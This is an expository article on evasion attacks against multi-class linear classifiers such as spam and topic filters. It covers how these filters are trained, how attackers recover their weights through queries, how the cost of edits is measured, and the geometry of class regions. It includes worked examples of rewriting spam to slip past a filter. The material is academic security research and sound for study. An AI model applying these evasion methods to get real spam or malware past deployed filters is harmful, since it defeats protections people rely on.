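# Evasion attacks on multi-class linear classifiers

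## What is a multi-class linear classifier, and what does it mean to evade one?

A multi-class linear classifier sorts inputs into several classes. For example, an e-mail filter might file each message under sports, politics, lifestyle or spam. The classifier computes a score for each class, a weighted sum of numbers describing the input, and outputs the class with the highest score. An evasion attack changes an input so that the trained classifier outputs a different class. Much of the early work concerns spam, where the attacker wants the message to reach a reader but can only change it in ways that still let it sell something.

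### From a message to a score

The classifier works on a list of numbers that represents the message. Each number is a feature, and the whole list is the feature vector $x$, with $D$ entries. For text, the features are often word counts. If the vocabulary is "cheap", "pills", "recipe" and "vote", the message "Cheap pills, cheap pills, order pills today" has the feature vector $(2, 3, 0, 0)$. The vector leaves out "order" and "today", which are not in the vocabulary, and does not record the sequence of the words. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of words, so nearly every entry in a typical vector is zero.

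Each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, with one weight per feature, and a constant $b_k$, usually called the bias. The product $w_k \cdot x$ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The classifier is then

$$f(x) = \arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot x + b_k),$$

where "argmax" picks out the $k$ for which the bracket is largest. Suppose that training has produced the weights below, which are invented for illustration.

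| Class | cheap | pills | recipe | vote | constant | score of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spam | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| lifestyle | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| politics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The filter outputs "spam". The score gap, which is the highest class score minus another class's score, is 5 for lifestyle and 7 for politics.

Only differences between classes matter here. Adding the same vector to all three rows of weights would raise or lower every score by the same amount and leave the winner in place. The quantity to watch is therefore the weight difference $w_k - w_j$. For spam against lifestyle it is $(0, 2, -3, -1)$, so the word "cheap" does nothing to separate these two classes, although it has a positive weight in both. The inputs that receive one particular class form that class's region, and two regions can meet only where their classes tie for the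 highest score. (The regions are also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.)

### Where the weights come from

One standard way to obtain weights is the linear support vector machine. In its basic form it handles two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Su, Li and Cui (2021), in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*, write the usual training problem for examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ as

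$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi} \ \tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The constraint requires every training example to be on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in absolute value, apart from any shortfall allowed by the slack. The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ falls short, and the constant $C$ sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. The first term keeps the weights small. Since the planes $w \cdot x + b = 1$ and $w \cdot x + b = -1$ are $2/\lVert w \rVert$ apart, smaller weights give a wider strip between the classes. Training balances the width of that strip against the total slack.

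The sign of a score has only two values, so it can't distinguish more than two classes. One-versus-rest training handles more by building one two-class machine per class. For example, the machine for lifestyle treats lifestyle messages as $+1$ and all others as $-1$. The combined classifier compares the machines' raw scores instead of their signs and outputs the class with the highest score, which is the argmax rule. Allwein, Schapire and Singer (2000), in *Reducing Multiclass to Binary*, treat this as one of several ways to break a many-class problem into two-class ones. Another is to train a machine for every pair of classes. If those machines vote, the combined classifier no longer has a single linear score per class, so it falls outside the definition used here.

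There is something slightly odd about one-versus-rest. No step in the training compares the lifestyle score with the politics score on the same message, yet that is the comparison the argmax rule goes on to make. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, avoid this by training all the classes in one optimisation. For the linear case the problem is

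$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_K,\,\xi} \ \tfrac12 \sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{y_i} \cdot x_i - w_k \cdot x_i + \delta_{y_i,k} \ge 1 - \xi_i \ \text{ for all } i, k,$$

where $y_i$ is now the number of the correct class and $\delta_{y_i,k}$ equals 1 if $k = y_i$ and 0 otherwise. For a rival class $k$, the constraint says that the correct class must lead by at least 1, less the slack. For $k = y_i$ the two scores cancel and all that remains is $\xi_i \ge 0$. Each example has a single slack shared among all its rivals, so the penalty depends only on the rival that comes closest to winning (or wins by most).

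Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016), in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, compare Crammer and Singer's method with several others, including an older joint method by Weston and Watkins that adds up the shortfalls against all rival classes. They note that Crammer and Singer originally left out the constants $b_k$, and that the optimal weight vectors sum to zero in both joint methods. With two classes, this means $w_2 = -w_1$, and both methods reduce to the ordinary two-class support vector machine. After comparing nine variants, they recommend Weston and Watkins's method in general, and one-versus-rest when training time is the main concern.

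The training method affects the values of the weights, and therefore how far a given message lies from the nearest boundary. The attacker's problem has the same form either way, because one-versus-rest and the joint methods both produce $K$ weight vectors and at most $K$ constants.

### Evasion, and how it differs from tampering with training

An attacker can interfere with a classifier during training or after it. In a poisoning attack, a spammer might slip mislabelled messages into the training data to try to shift the weights. If he rewrites his own message instead and the weights stay fixed, he is carrying out an evasion attack. In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review of the field, Biggio and Roli distinguish the two by what the attacker can manipulate, which is both training and test data in poisoning but only test data in evasion. Evasion research usually holds the classifier fixed during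 the attack. This is a simplification, because a working spam filter may be retrained next week, but it makes the smallest change that evades the classifier well defined.

The theory of evasion attacks began with spam filtering. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled a spammer who knows everything about a naive Bayes filter (a simple probabilistic classifier whose decision is a sum of per-word contributions) and computed the smallest rewrite that would get a message past it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered perfect knowledge unrealistic. They studied attacks on two-class linear classifiers in which the attacker can only submit messages and see how they were classified. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the analysis to any two-class classifier with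 at least one convex region, such as an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere. Xiao, Stibor and Eckert (2012) extended it to more than two classes in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*. All of this work predates the discovery in 2014 that tiny changes to images could fool deep neural networks. Many later papers treated that discovery as the start of the field, a date that Biggio and Roli take care to correct.

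Evasion of a classifier with more than two classes can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the class in advance. The distinction disappears with two classes, because only one class is wrong. Xiao and colleagues illustrate targeted evasion with an advertiser of pharmaceutical products facing a filter that sorts mail by topic. He would rather have his message filed under lifestyle than under politics, because readers of lifestyle mail are more likely to be customers and the message looks less out of place there. Biggio and Roli call untargeted evasion "error-generic" and targeted evasion "error-specific", and use "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular inputs or users.

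### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows the weights and constants can work out the smallest change that evades the filter without querying it. Assuming the attacker has this knowledge is the most pessimistic assumption for the defender, which makes it useful for testing.

Access to raw scores turns out to be nearly as good for a linear classifier. The attacker submits an input, notes the $K$ scores, raises one feature by 1 and submits the result. The change in each class's score is that class's weight for the feature. Repeating this for every feature takes $D + 1$ submissions in all and recovers every weight exactly, and the constants follow by subtraction. (This supposes that the system reports the scores unrounded and accepts any feature vector.)

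The attacker's task is harder when the system returns only the winning class. Submitting an input and seeing only this label is called a label query, or a "membership query" in the papers. Such queries can be very easy to make. For example, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) mentions opening a dummy account with a public e-mail provider and sending test messages to it. The starting information varies between papers. Lowd and Meek give the attacker one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. Xiao and colleagues give the attacker only the original spam, with no example from any other class, so the attacker must first find the other classes' regions.

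In an intermediate case, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but not its weights. He can then collect similar data, train a substitute classifier and attack it, hoping the same change will also work on the original.

All the query papers named here assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any feature vector. Lowd and Meek call this an idealisation. But an attacker can hardly do without some knowledge of the features. Biggio and Roli give the example of an attacker who pads a malicious program with code that never runs. If the detector monitors what programs do when they run, the padding has no effect, and the attacker learns nothing from the detector's answers.

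### What a change costs

A spammer can turn any message into lifestyle mail by replacing it with a recipe, so the problem is only interesting if changes are penalized. The adversarial cost measures how far the altered input $x'$ is from $x$, the input the attacker would ideally have sent. The change is $r = x' - x$. If the spammer deletes all three occurrences of "pills" and adds "recipe" four times, the two nonzero entries of $r$ are $-3$ and $4$.

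- The $\ell_1$ cost adds up the absolute changes: $3 + 4 = 7$. For word counts this is the number of words added or removed, and swapping one word for another counts as two.
- The weighted $\ell_1$ cost, $\sum_d c_d |r_d|$, gives each feature its own price $c_d$. If deleting "pills" costs 5 per occurrence and adding "recipe" costs 1, the total is $5 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 4 = 19$.
- The $\ell_2$ cost is ordinary straight-line distance: $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.
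- The $\ell_\infty$ cost is the largest single change, here 4. Any number of other features could move by up to 4 at no extra charge.

Weighted $\ell_1$ suits spam best, and the papers on label queries concentrate on it. Lowd and Meek observe that removing the product's name from an advertisement should count for more than removing most other words. The longer paper by Nelson and colleagues also allows an infinite weight for a feature the attacker must not change and a weight of zero for one he does not care about. For images, Biggio and Roli write that $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ normally lead to slight changes across all the pixels, which look like a faint blur, while $\ell_1$ leads to heavy changes in a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper.

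None of these formulas measures whether the altered message still makes sense. Feature bounds rule out some nonsense, such as a word that occurs minus two times, but a fluent rewrite and a jumble of stray words could both be at an $\ell_1$ distance of 7 from the original.

### Minimal adversarial cost and near-minimal disguises

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost at which the attacker can reach the class he wants. Lowd and Meek defined it for two classes, and Xiao and colleagues give each class its own value:

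$$\mathrm{MAC}(k, x) = \min_{x' :\, f(x') = k} a(x', x), \qquad k \ne f(x),$$

where $a$ is the adversarial cost. An untargeted attacker pays the smallest of these values over all the wrong classes.

In the four-word filter example, let the cost of an edit be the number of words added or removed. Each added "recipe" lowers the spam score by 1 and raises the lifestyle score by 2, which closes the gap between them by 3, and no other single edit closes it by more. The gap is 5, so two additions are needed, and the minimal adversarial cost for lifestyle is 2. For politics, the best word to add is "vote", which also closes the gap by 3, but that gap is 7, so the minimal cost is 3. The pharmaceutical advertiser prefers lifestyle, which also has the lower cost here, but an attacker's preferred class won't always have the lowest cost.

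If the features could take fractional values, $5/3$ of a "recipe" would bring spam and lifestyle to an exact tie. Whether the tied input counts as lifestyle depends on how the classifier breaks ties. If ties go to spam, the attacker can evade at a cost as close to $5/3$ as he likes, but not at exactly $5/3$, which is why Nelson and colleagues define the quantity as a greatest lower bound (an infimum) instead of a minimum.

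An attacker who sees only labels does not know where the boundaries are and cannot expect to find the minimum exactly. The goal in the papers is therefore a near-minimal disguise, called an $\varepsilon$-IMAC (approximate instance of minimal adversarial cost), which is an input of the wanted class that costs at most $(1 + \varepsilon)$ times the minimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a minimum of 2 words, any lifestyle message within 3 edits of the original qualifies. Deleting "pills" three times qualifies because it lowers the spam score to 2, below the lifestyle score of 3, although the advertisement then no longer mentions its product. If the cost of removing "pills" goes back up to 5, this disguise costs 15, while adding "recipe" twice still costs 2.

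Biggio and Roli prefer to fix a limit $d_{\max}$ on the change and let the attacker maximise the wrong class's lead within it. They consider it a misconception that adversarial inputs should be minimally changed, because the smallest successful change measures how sensitive a classifier is, whereas a real attacker who can change the input further may prefer a safer margin. The two formulations are still linked, because under a given cost function the attacker can reach the wanted class if $d_{\max}$ is above the minimal adversarial cost, but not if it is below.

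## Why are linear classifiers used on large, sparse data?

Linear classifiers take little computation to train and run when most features are zero. The time needed to classify a message depends on how many different words it contains, not on the size of the vocabulary. On some kinds of text, linear classifiers are also about as accurate as neural networks that take hundreds of times longer to train.

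### The cost of one prediction

A program can store a sparse vector as a list of its non-zero entries and their positions. The spam message from the four-word example, $(2, 3, 0, 0)$, becomes "feature 1 is 2, feature 2 is 3". To compute the spam score, the program multiplies the weights of "cheap" and "pills" by 2 and 3, then adds the products and the constant. It can skip the weights of "recipe" and "vote", which would be multiplied by zero. With $K$ classes, a prediction takes about $K$ multiplications and $K$ additions per non-zero feature.

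Skipping the zeros saves a lot of computation on 20 Newsgroups, a standard test for text classifiers. The task is to work out which of 20 online discussion groups each of about 19,000 messages came from. One public copy, *20 news group (20ng)*, is stored as a compressed sparse row matrix, which lists the non-zero entries of one message after another. The version that Xiao and colleagues used has 61,188 word features, so a linear classifier for it has about 1.22 million weights. Classifying a message with 150 distinct words would take $150 \times 20 = 3{,}000$ multiplications, about 400 times fewer than if the program also multiplied the zeros. Doubling the vocabulary would double the memory needed for the weights, but this message would still take 3,000 multiplications.

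The figure of 150 is a realistic assumption. The version used in *A Sequential Dual Method for Large Scale Multi-Class Linear SVMs* (Keerthi, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2008) works out to about 80 non-zero features per message. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, gives an average of 159 non-zero features out of 34,118 for a subset of four groups.

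Many text classifiers replace the raw counts with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) features. Each count is multiplied by a factor that is smaller for words found in many documents, so "the" has little influence. A zero count stays zero, so the vector remains as sparse as before. Subtracting each feature's average, a common step with other kinds of data, would make nearly every entry non-zero and lose the benefits of sparsity.

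### The cost of training

Training can exploit the zeros in the same way. Keerthi and colleagues' sequential dual method solves Crammer and Singer's joint training problem by writing each weight vector as a sum of training examples,

$$w_k = \sum_i \alpha_{i,k}\, x_i,$$

and searching for the best coefficients $\alpha_{i,k}$. An example's coefficient is positive or zero for its correct class and negative or zero for every other class, and its coefficients sum to zero. The method visits the examples one at a time. At each visit it computes the example's $K$ scores, finds the best new coefficients for that example with all the others fixed, and adds the corresponding multiples of $x_i$ to the weight vectors. Computing the scores and updating the weights both involve only the example's non-zero features.

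If there are $N$ examples with $\bar n$ non-zero features on average, one pass over the data takes on the order of $N K \bar n$ operations. For Keerthi and colleagues' version of 20 Newsgroups, with 15,935 training messages, that is about 25 million multiplications for the scores and at most about as many for the updates. An ordinary processor can do these in well under a second. With dense vectors, the scores alone would need about 20 billion multiplications. The total number of operations also depends on the number of passes, which Keerthi and colleagues assume to be small in practice.

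Crammer and Singer's own algorithm always updated the example that most violated the optimality conditions. Finding that example requires keeping track of every example, so one update takes about as much computation as a full pass of the sequential method. This makes sense for kernel machines, a non-linear relative of linear classifiers, because they already have to compare an example with the whole training set to score it. A linear classifier has explicit weight vectors, so it can score an example without using the others.

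Keerthi and colleagues also timed one-versus-rest training against the two joint methods on two data sets, and all three took nearly the same time to reach their final accuracy. This weakens Doğan and colleagues' case for choosing one-versus-rest to save time, at least when the classifier is linear. On each of five data sets, the joint methods' average accuracy was also within about one percentage point of one-versus-rest's.

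LIBLINEAR, an open-source library for training linear classifiers, includes a variant of the sequential method. In *LIBLINEAR*, the paper that introduced the library, Fan, Chang and colleagues (2008) report training a two-class newsgroup classifier with 1.36 million features in less than a second, excluding the time to read the data from disk. The classifier labeled 96.6% of the test messages correctly. National Taiwan University's *LIBLINEAR* web page compares the library with LIBSVM, a more general program that also handles kernels. Five-fold cross-validation on 20,242 documents with 47,236 features took 2.9 seconds with LIBLINEAR and 345.6 seconds with LIBSVM, with accuracies of 97.0% and 96.8%. These timings are for two classes, and one-versus-rest training with $K$ classes takes roughly $K$ times as long. According to the page, the default solver may be slow on data other than documents.

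### Why a flat boundary is often enough

With more features than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit its training data perfectly. Suppose the feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of the training messages are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any targets $t_1, \dots, t_N$ there is a weight vector $w$ with $w \cdot x_i = t_i$ for every $i$. Using each class's one-versus-rest labels as the targets for its weight vector gives a classifier with no training errors. Xiao and colleagues had 7,505 training messages and 61,188 features, and their classifier reached 100% training accuracy in every class.

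We can infer very little about new messages from this, because the same algebra works with randomly assigned labels. Keerthi and colleagues' classifiers got about 85% of held-out newsgroup messages right, which is good for 20 classes and has more to do with language than with algebra. Many words are evidence for a topic on their own, and the evidence roughly adds up. For example, a message containing "orbit", "launch" and "shuttle" is more likely to be about space than a message containing only one of them. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026) found that a support vector machine on TF-IDF features was competitive at judging sentiment, and concluded that such signals are "often linearly separable". Competitive test accuracy only supports the weaker conclusion that a flat boundary is approximately right.

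A linear score can't represent a word whose effect depends on another word. For example, no linear classifier can label "good" and "not bad" favourable while labelling "bad" and "not good" unfavourable. Let $g$, $b$ and $n$ be the weight differences (favourable minus unfavourable) for "good", "bad" and "not", and $c$ the difference in constants. "Good" requires $g + c > 0$ and "not good" requires $n + g + c < 0$, so $n$ must be negative. But "bad" requires $b + c < 0$ and "not bad" requires $n + b + c > 0$, so $n$ must also be positive, which is a contradiction.

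The usual remedy is to treat "not good" as a single feature. Such features, called n-grams, recover some of the word order that single-word counts discard. They also multiply the number of features, though each message remains sparse.

*Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Galke, Diera and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough measure of what is lost by using a linear classifier. It compares linear support vector machines with two neural language models, BERT and the later DeBERTa. Google pre-trained BERT on a large body of text, and users fine-tune it on labelled examples; DeBERTa is a model of the same type. The comparison includes MR, a set of short film reviews that are either favourable or unfavourable.

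| Accuracy (%) | 20 Newsgroups | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, single words | 83.4 | 76.4 |
| Linear SVM, runs of up to three words | 83.4 | 77.4 |
| BERT without word positions | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| BERT | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| DeBERTa | 87.6 | 90.0 |

The linear classifier is about 4 points behind at identifying newsgroups, which depends mostly on vocabulary. On film reviews it is 10 to 14 points behind, and adding n-grams recovers only one point. BERT loses 6 points on the reviews when word positions are removed, which suggests that word order accounts for a large part of the gap. This comparison may exaggerate the role of word order, since BERT learned to use positions in pre-training. The best result that Galke and colleagues list for MR is 92.4%, from the much larger model GPT-3 with examples in its prompt.

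### Long documents and plentiful labels

The case for linear classifiers is stronger on long documents. In *Linear Classifier*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared BERT with one-versus-rest support vector machines trained on single-word TF-IDF features, using six sets of legal texts. Four of the sets appear below. The scores are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each document has exactly one label, as in SCOTUS (US Supreme Court opinions) and LEDGAR (contract clauses). Documents in the other two sets can have several labels. The third column comes from an earlier benchmark by Chalkidis and colleagues.

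| Data set | Linear | BERT, run directly | BERT, earlier benchmark | Training time, linear | Training time, BERT run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTUS | 78.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 | 1 min 11 s | 3 h 21 min |
| LEDGAR | 86.4 | 87.0 | 87.6 | 28 s | 43 h 48 min |
| EUR-LEX | 72.0 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 4 min 2 s | 38 h 14 min |
| ECtHR (A) | 64.0 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 28 s | 5 h 8 min |

BERT's training times include a search for good settings on four graphics processors, while the linear classifiers ran on an ordinary processor. BERT still took 1 hour 24 minutes on SCOTUS in the earlier benchmark, which used fixed settings. The linear models are also much smaller, with about 2 million weights for SCOTUS compared with BERT's 110 million.

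On ECtHR (A), a set of human rights cases, BERT's score depends heavily on how it is used. By default, BERT processes only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a document. The earlier benchmark split each case into up to 64 segments and combined the results, which raised the score by 9 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier is worth running even if one intends to use BERT, because it can reveal that BERT isn't working properly. On SCOTUS, BERT still scored below the linear classifier with the same splitting. Two models pre-trained on legal text did better than BERT there, at 76.4 and 76.6, but also scored below the linear classifier.

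The choice of classifier also depends on the amount of labelled data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares a pre-trained neural encoder with logistic regression (another way of training a linear classifier) on the same examples, which a large language model had labelled. The encoder needed far fewer examples to reach a given accuracy, but once there were a few thousand, it was no more accurate than the linear classifier.

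*Baszta* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe text in Polish, compared logistic regression with HerBERT, a fine-tuned neural model. On text like the training data, logistic regression scored 0.868 and HerBERT scored 0.911, averaged over the labels. On text from a different source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. HerBERT's lead was slightly smaller on the unfamiliar text, although pre-training might be expected to help most there.

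### Where linear classifiers are in use

In recent papers, linear classifiers are most commonly used for topic labelling and similar office tasks. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) cites a study in which linear support vector machines were comparable with pre-trained models on news articles, newsgroup messages and IT support tickets. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) compares linear classifiers with large language models on software bug reports. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) still trains its support vector machine with LIBLINEAR's solver. National Taiwan University released a new version of that library in December 2025. Most of these papers use the linear classifier as a baseline, so they are only weak evidence that linear classifiers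 are used in products.

*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) argues more directly for using linear classifiers when researchers classify text in bulk on shared computers. A naive Bayes classifier, which also gives each class a linear score, trains in under a second on an ordinary processor and then takes less than a millisecond per text. The paper argues that moving to a large language model adds needless cost and complexity for a project that already has labelled data. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025) is more reserved and sees TF-IDF features as effective in "specific, niche roles".

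Linear classifiers are also used for problems with very many labels, although the number of classes makes them harder to store and run. AmazonCat-13K, a public set of product descriptions, has 13,330 labels and 203,882 features. A full set of weights would have 2.7 billion entries and need about 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. Systems for such problems often discard small weights, or arrange the labels in a tree to avoid scoring every one. A product can have several labels, so these systems output a list rather than only the highest-scoring label.

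*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) cites the SpamAssassin mail filter as an example of a linear classifier used in security. It also describes linear classifiers as well suited to phones and embedded devices, where storage, processing time and power are limited. For example, a malware detector on a phone has to check every new app without draining the battery.

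Developers of language models use linear classifiers to choose training text. The team behind DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark for training data, selected web pages with fastText, which learns a vector $v_g$ for each n-gram $g$ and a vector $u_k$ for each class. It averages the n-gram vectors over the page and multiplies the average by $u_k$. If $g$ occurs $c_g$ times among $n$ n-grams in total, the score is

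$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_g c_g \,(u_k \cdot v_g),$$

so $u_k \cdot v_g$ is an ordinary weight on the normalised count $c_g/n$. FastText was less accurate than the linear support vector machine on 20 Newsgroups in Galke and colleagues' comparison (79.4% against 83.4%), but speed matters more when there are billions of pages to score.

### Readable weights

A linear classifier is also easy to inspect, because one can sort a class's weights and read the top words. In an example from the scikit-learn documentation, the top ten words for the atheism newsgroup include "atheists" and "god", but also "keith", "livesey", "caltech" and "sgi". The last four are names of people and institutions, so the classifier has partly learned who posts in the group. An auditor who sees this can remove the names from the training data. The list also contains "com", "edu" and "writes", which are common across newsgroups.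 Like "cheap" in the four-word filter, they may have similar weights in other classes, so the auditor should also look at the differences in weight between classes.

A linear classifier's weights are also useful to an attacker. With word counts as features, adding "recipe" once changes the gap between the lifestyle and spam scores by the same amount in every message, so an attacker who has read the weights once can reuse what he learned. (This is only approximately true if the counts are normalised for message length.) In a neural network, the effect of adding a word can change from one message to the next. A linear classifier with mostly zero weights needs less memory, which matters on a phone, and is easier to interpret, but it can also be easier to evade. Demontis and colleagues argue that evenly distributed weights are more secure because they force the attacker to change more features.

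## What shape are the regions assigned to the classes?

Each region is convex, with flat sides and at most one side per rival class. If there are more features than classes and the features can take any value, every region extends to infinity. Both facts follow from the argmax rule, so they hold however the classifier was trained.

For example, a filter might have three features, the counts of "price", "match" and "vote", and three classes. The class "sale" has weights $(3,0,0)$, "sport" has $(0,2,0)$ and "politics" has $(0,0,1)$, and the constants are zero. The message $(2,1,1)$, which contains "price" twice and the other two words once each, scores 6 for sale, 2 for sport and 1 for politics. The filter outputs "sale", which leads sport by 4 and politics by 5.

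### From scores to half-spaces

Write $p$, $m$ and $v$ for the three counts. A message is in the sale region if neither rival has a higher score:

$$3p \ge 2m \quad\text{and}\quad 3p \ge v.$$

Each inequality holds on one side of a plane. The points on one side of a plane form a half-space, so the sale region is the overlap of two half-spaces. (These inequalities put tied messages in both regions, which only matters on the boundary.)

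With $K$ classes, an input $x$ is in the region of class $k$ if

$$g_j(x) = (w_k - w_j)\cdot x + (b_k - b_j) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every rival } j.$$

Here $g_j(x)$ is the score gap over rival $j$. There are $K-1$ rivals, so the region is an intersection of $K-1$ half-spaces.

To see that the region is convex, take two inputs $x$ and $y$ in it and any point $z = tx + (1-t)y$ on the line between them, with $0 \le t \le 1$. The gap is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so

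$$g_j(z) = t\,g_j(x) + (1-t)\,g_j(y).$$

Neither term on the right is negative, so $g_j(z) \ge 0$ for every rival and $z$ is in the region too. Blending two sale messages therefore cannot produce a sport message. For example, the sale message $(2,1,1)$ has gaps of 4 and 5, and the sale message $(2,2,5)$ has gaps of 2 and 1. Their midpoint $(2, 1.5, 3)$ has the average gaps, 3 and 3.

Feature bounds add more half-spaces but leave the region convex. Xiao and colleagues give every feature a lower and an upper limit, so at most $K + 2D - 1$ half-spaces define the region. In their newsgroup experiment, 19 of these come from rival classes and 122,376 from the limits on word counts.

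### Facets, and rivals that have none

A facet is smaller than the plane that contains it. Sale and sport tie on the plane $3p = 2m$. At $(2,3,1)$ they tie at 6 and politics scores 1, so this point is on the facet between them. At $(2,3,9)$ they still tie at 6, but politics scores 9, so this point is on the same plane but inside the politics region.

Sometimes two classes never tie for first place. Suppose there is a single feature $x$, and classes A, B and C score $0$, $x-1$ and $2x-4$. A wins up to $x = 1$, B wins from 1 to 3, and C wins from 3 upwards. A and C tie at $x = 2$, where both score 0, but B scores 1 there. A outscores B when $x < 1$ and outscores C when $x < 2$, so the second inequality is redundant and C contributes no facet to A's region. An attacker moving in a straight line from A to C has to cross B, so the smallest change that takes an input out of A's region never leads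 to C.

Xiao and colleagues assume that the weight vectors are linearly independent, so for any $K$ scores, some feature vector produces them. Every pair of classes then ties for first place somewhere, and each region has a facet for every rival class. With 20 classes, there are 190 facets, one for each pair. The assumption fails for the two joint training methods described earlier, because their optimal weight vectors sum to zero. But the argument only needs the $K-1$ differences between one class's weight vector and the others to be independent, which is possible even when the weight vectors sum to zero. Feature bounds can still remove a facet, for instance if the two classes tie for first place only at negative word counts.

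A class can also have no region. If the filter had a fourth class with weights $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, the average of the other three weight vectors, and a constant of zero, its score would always be the average of the other three scores, so it could never be strictly the highest. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such classes in 150 language and translation models. The last layer of these models is a linear classifier with around a thousand features or fewer, and its classes are words or pieces of words, often tens of thousands of them. To test a class, they used a linear programme (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) to search for an input that satisfies all the class's inequalities. Only 13 models had classes with no such input, and these classes were mostly rare, noisy vocabulary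 items. A text classifier with far more features than classes cannot have this problem if the weight differences are linearly independent.

### The same partition as a power diagram

The regions can also be pictured in terms of distances. A Voronoi diagram assigns every point of space to the nearest of a set of points called sites. A power diagram also gives each site $s_k$ a sphere of radius $r_k$. It assigns $x$ to the site with the smallest power distance, $\lVert x - s_k \rVert^2 - r_k^2$, so enlarging a sphere enlarges its site's region. Borgwardt (2013), in *On Soft Power Diagrams*, notes that support vector machines trained jointly on all classes produce power diagrams.

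To turn a linear classifier into a power diagram, place the sites at $s_k = w_k$ and set $r_k^2 = \lVert w_k \rVert^2 + 2b_k$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\lVert x - w_k \rVert^2 - r_k^2 &= \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,w_k \cdot x + \lVert w_k \rVert^2 - \lVert w_k \rVert^2 - 2b_k \\ &= \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,(w_k \cdot x + b_k).\end{aligned}$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so the class with the highest score has the smallest power distance. If a negative constant makes some $r_k^2$ negative, adding the same amount to all the constants fixes this without changing any label.

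In the three-word filter, the squared radii are 9 for sale, 4 for sport and 1 for politics. The spheres change which class comes first for the message $(0,1,1)$. Its squared distances from the three sites are 11, 2 and 1, so the politics site is nearest. Subtracting the squared radii gives 2, −2 and 0, so sport now has the smallest value. Sport also has the highest score, since the scores are 0, 2 and 1.

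If all the radii are equal, the power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (2022) gives the equivalent condition $b_k = -\tfrac14 \lVert w_k \rVert^2$ for sites at half the weight vectors. A filter that assigns each message to the class with the nearest average message satisfies this condition, with $w_k$ equal to twice the average, so it is also a multi-class linear classifier.

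The sites are not, in general, typical members of their classes. As with the four-word filter, adding one vector $u$ to every $w_k$ changes no label, but it moves every site by $u$. With $u = (0,10,0)$, the sale site moves from $(3,0,0)$ to $(3,10,0)$, a point that the filter labels "sport", by 20 to 9 under the original weights. Multiplying all the weights and constants by 10 also leaves the regions unchanged, but it makes every score gap ten times larger. A score gap must therefore be divided by some measure of the size of the weight difference to give a distance.

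### Regions that extend to infinity

If the $D$ features can take any real values and there are at most $D+1$ classes, every non-empty region is unbounded.

For class $k$, let $n_j = w_k - w_j$ be the weight difference from rival $j$. There are at most $D$ of these vectors. It is enough to find a non-zero direction $u$ with $n_j \cdot u \ge 0$ for every rival, because then

$$g_j(x + tu) = g_j(x) + t\,(n_j \cdot u) \ge g_j(x) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

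and an input that starts in the region can move along $u$ forever without leaving it. If the vectors $n_j$ span fewer than $D$ dimensions, some non-zero $u$ is perpendicular to all of them, and moving along it changes none of the gaps. Otherwise there are exactly $D$ of them and they are linearly independent. The equations $n_j \cdot u = 1$ then have a solution, and moving along it increases every gap without limit.

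A bounded region therefore needs at least $D+1$ facets, which takes at least $D+2$ classes. The one-feature example has the minimum of three classes, and B's region is the interval from 1 to 3. In the three-word filter, the fourth class had no region, but raising its constant from 0 to 1 gives it an unbounded one. It then wins at every multiple of $(2,3,6)$, including $(0,0,0)$. At $(2,3,6)$ itself, it scores 7 and the others all score 6. Its region is a tube with three flat sides, and the tube is endless because three sides can't close off a region in three dimensions.

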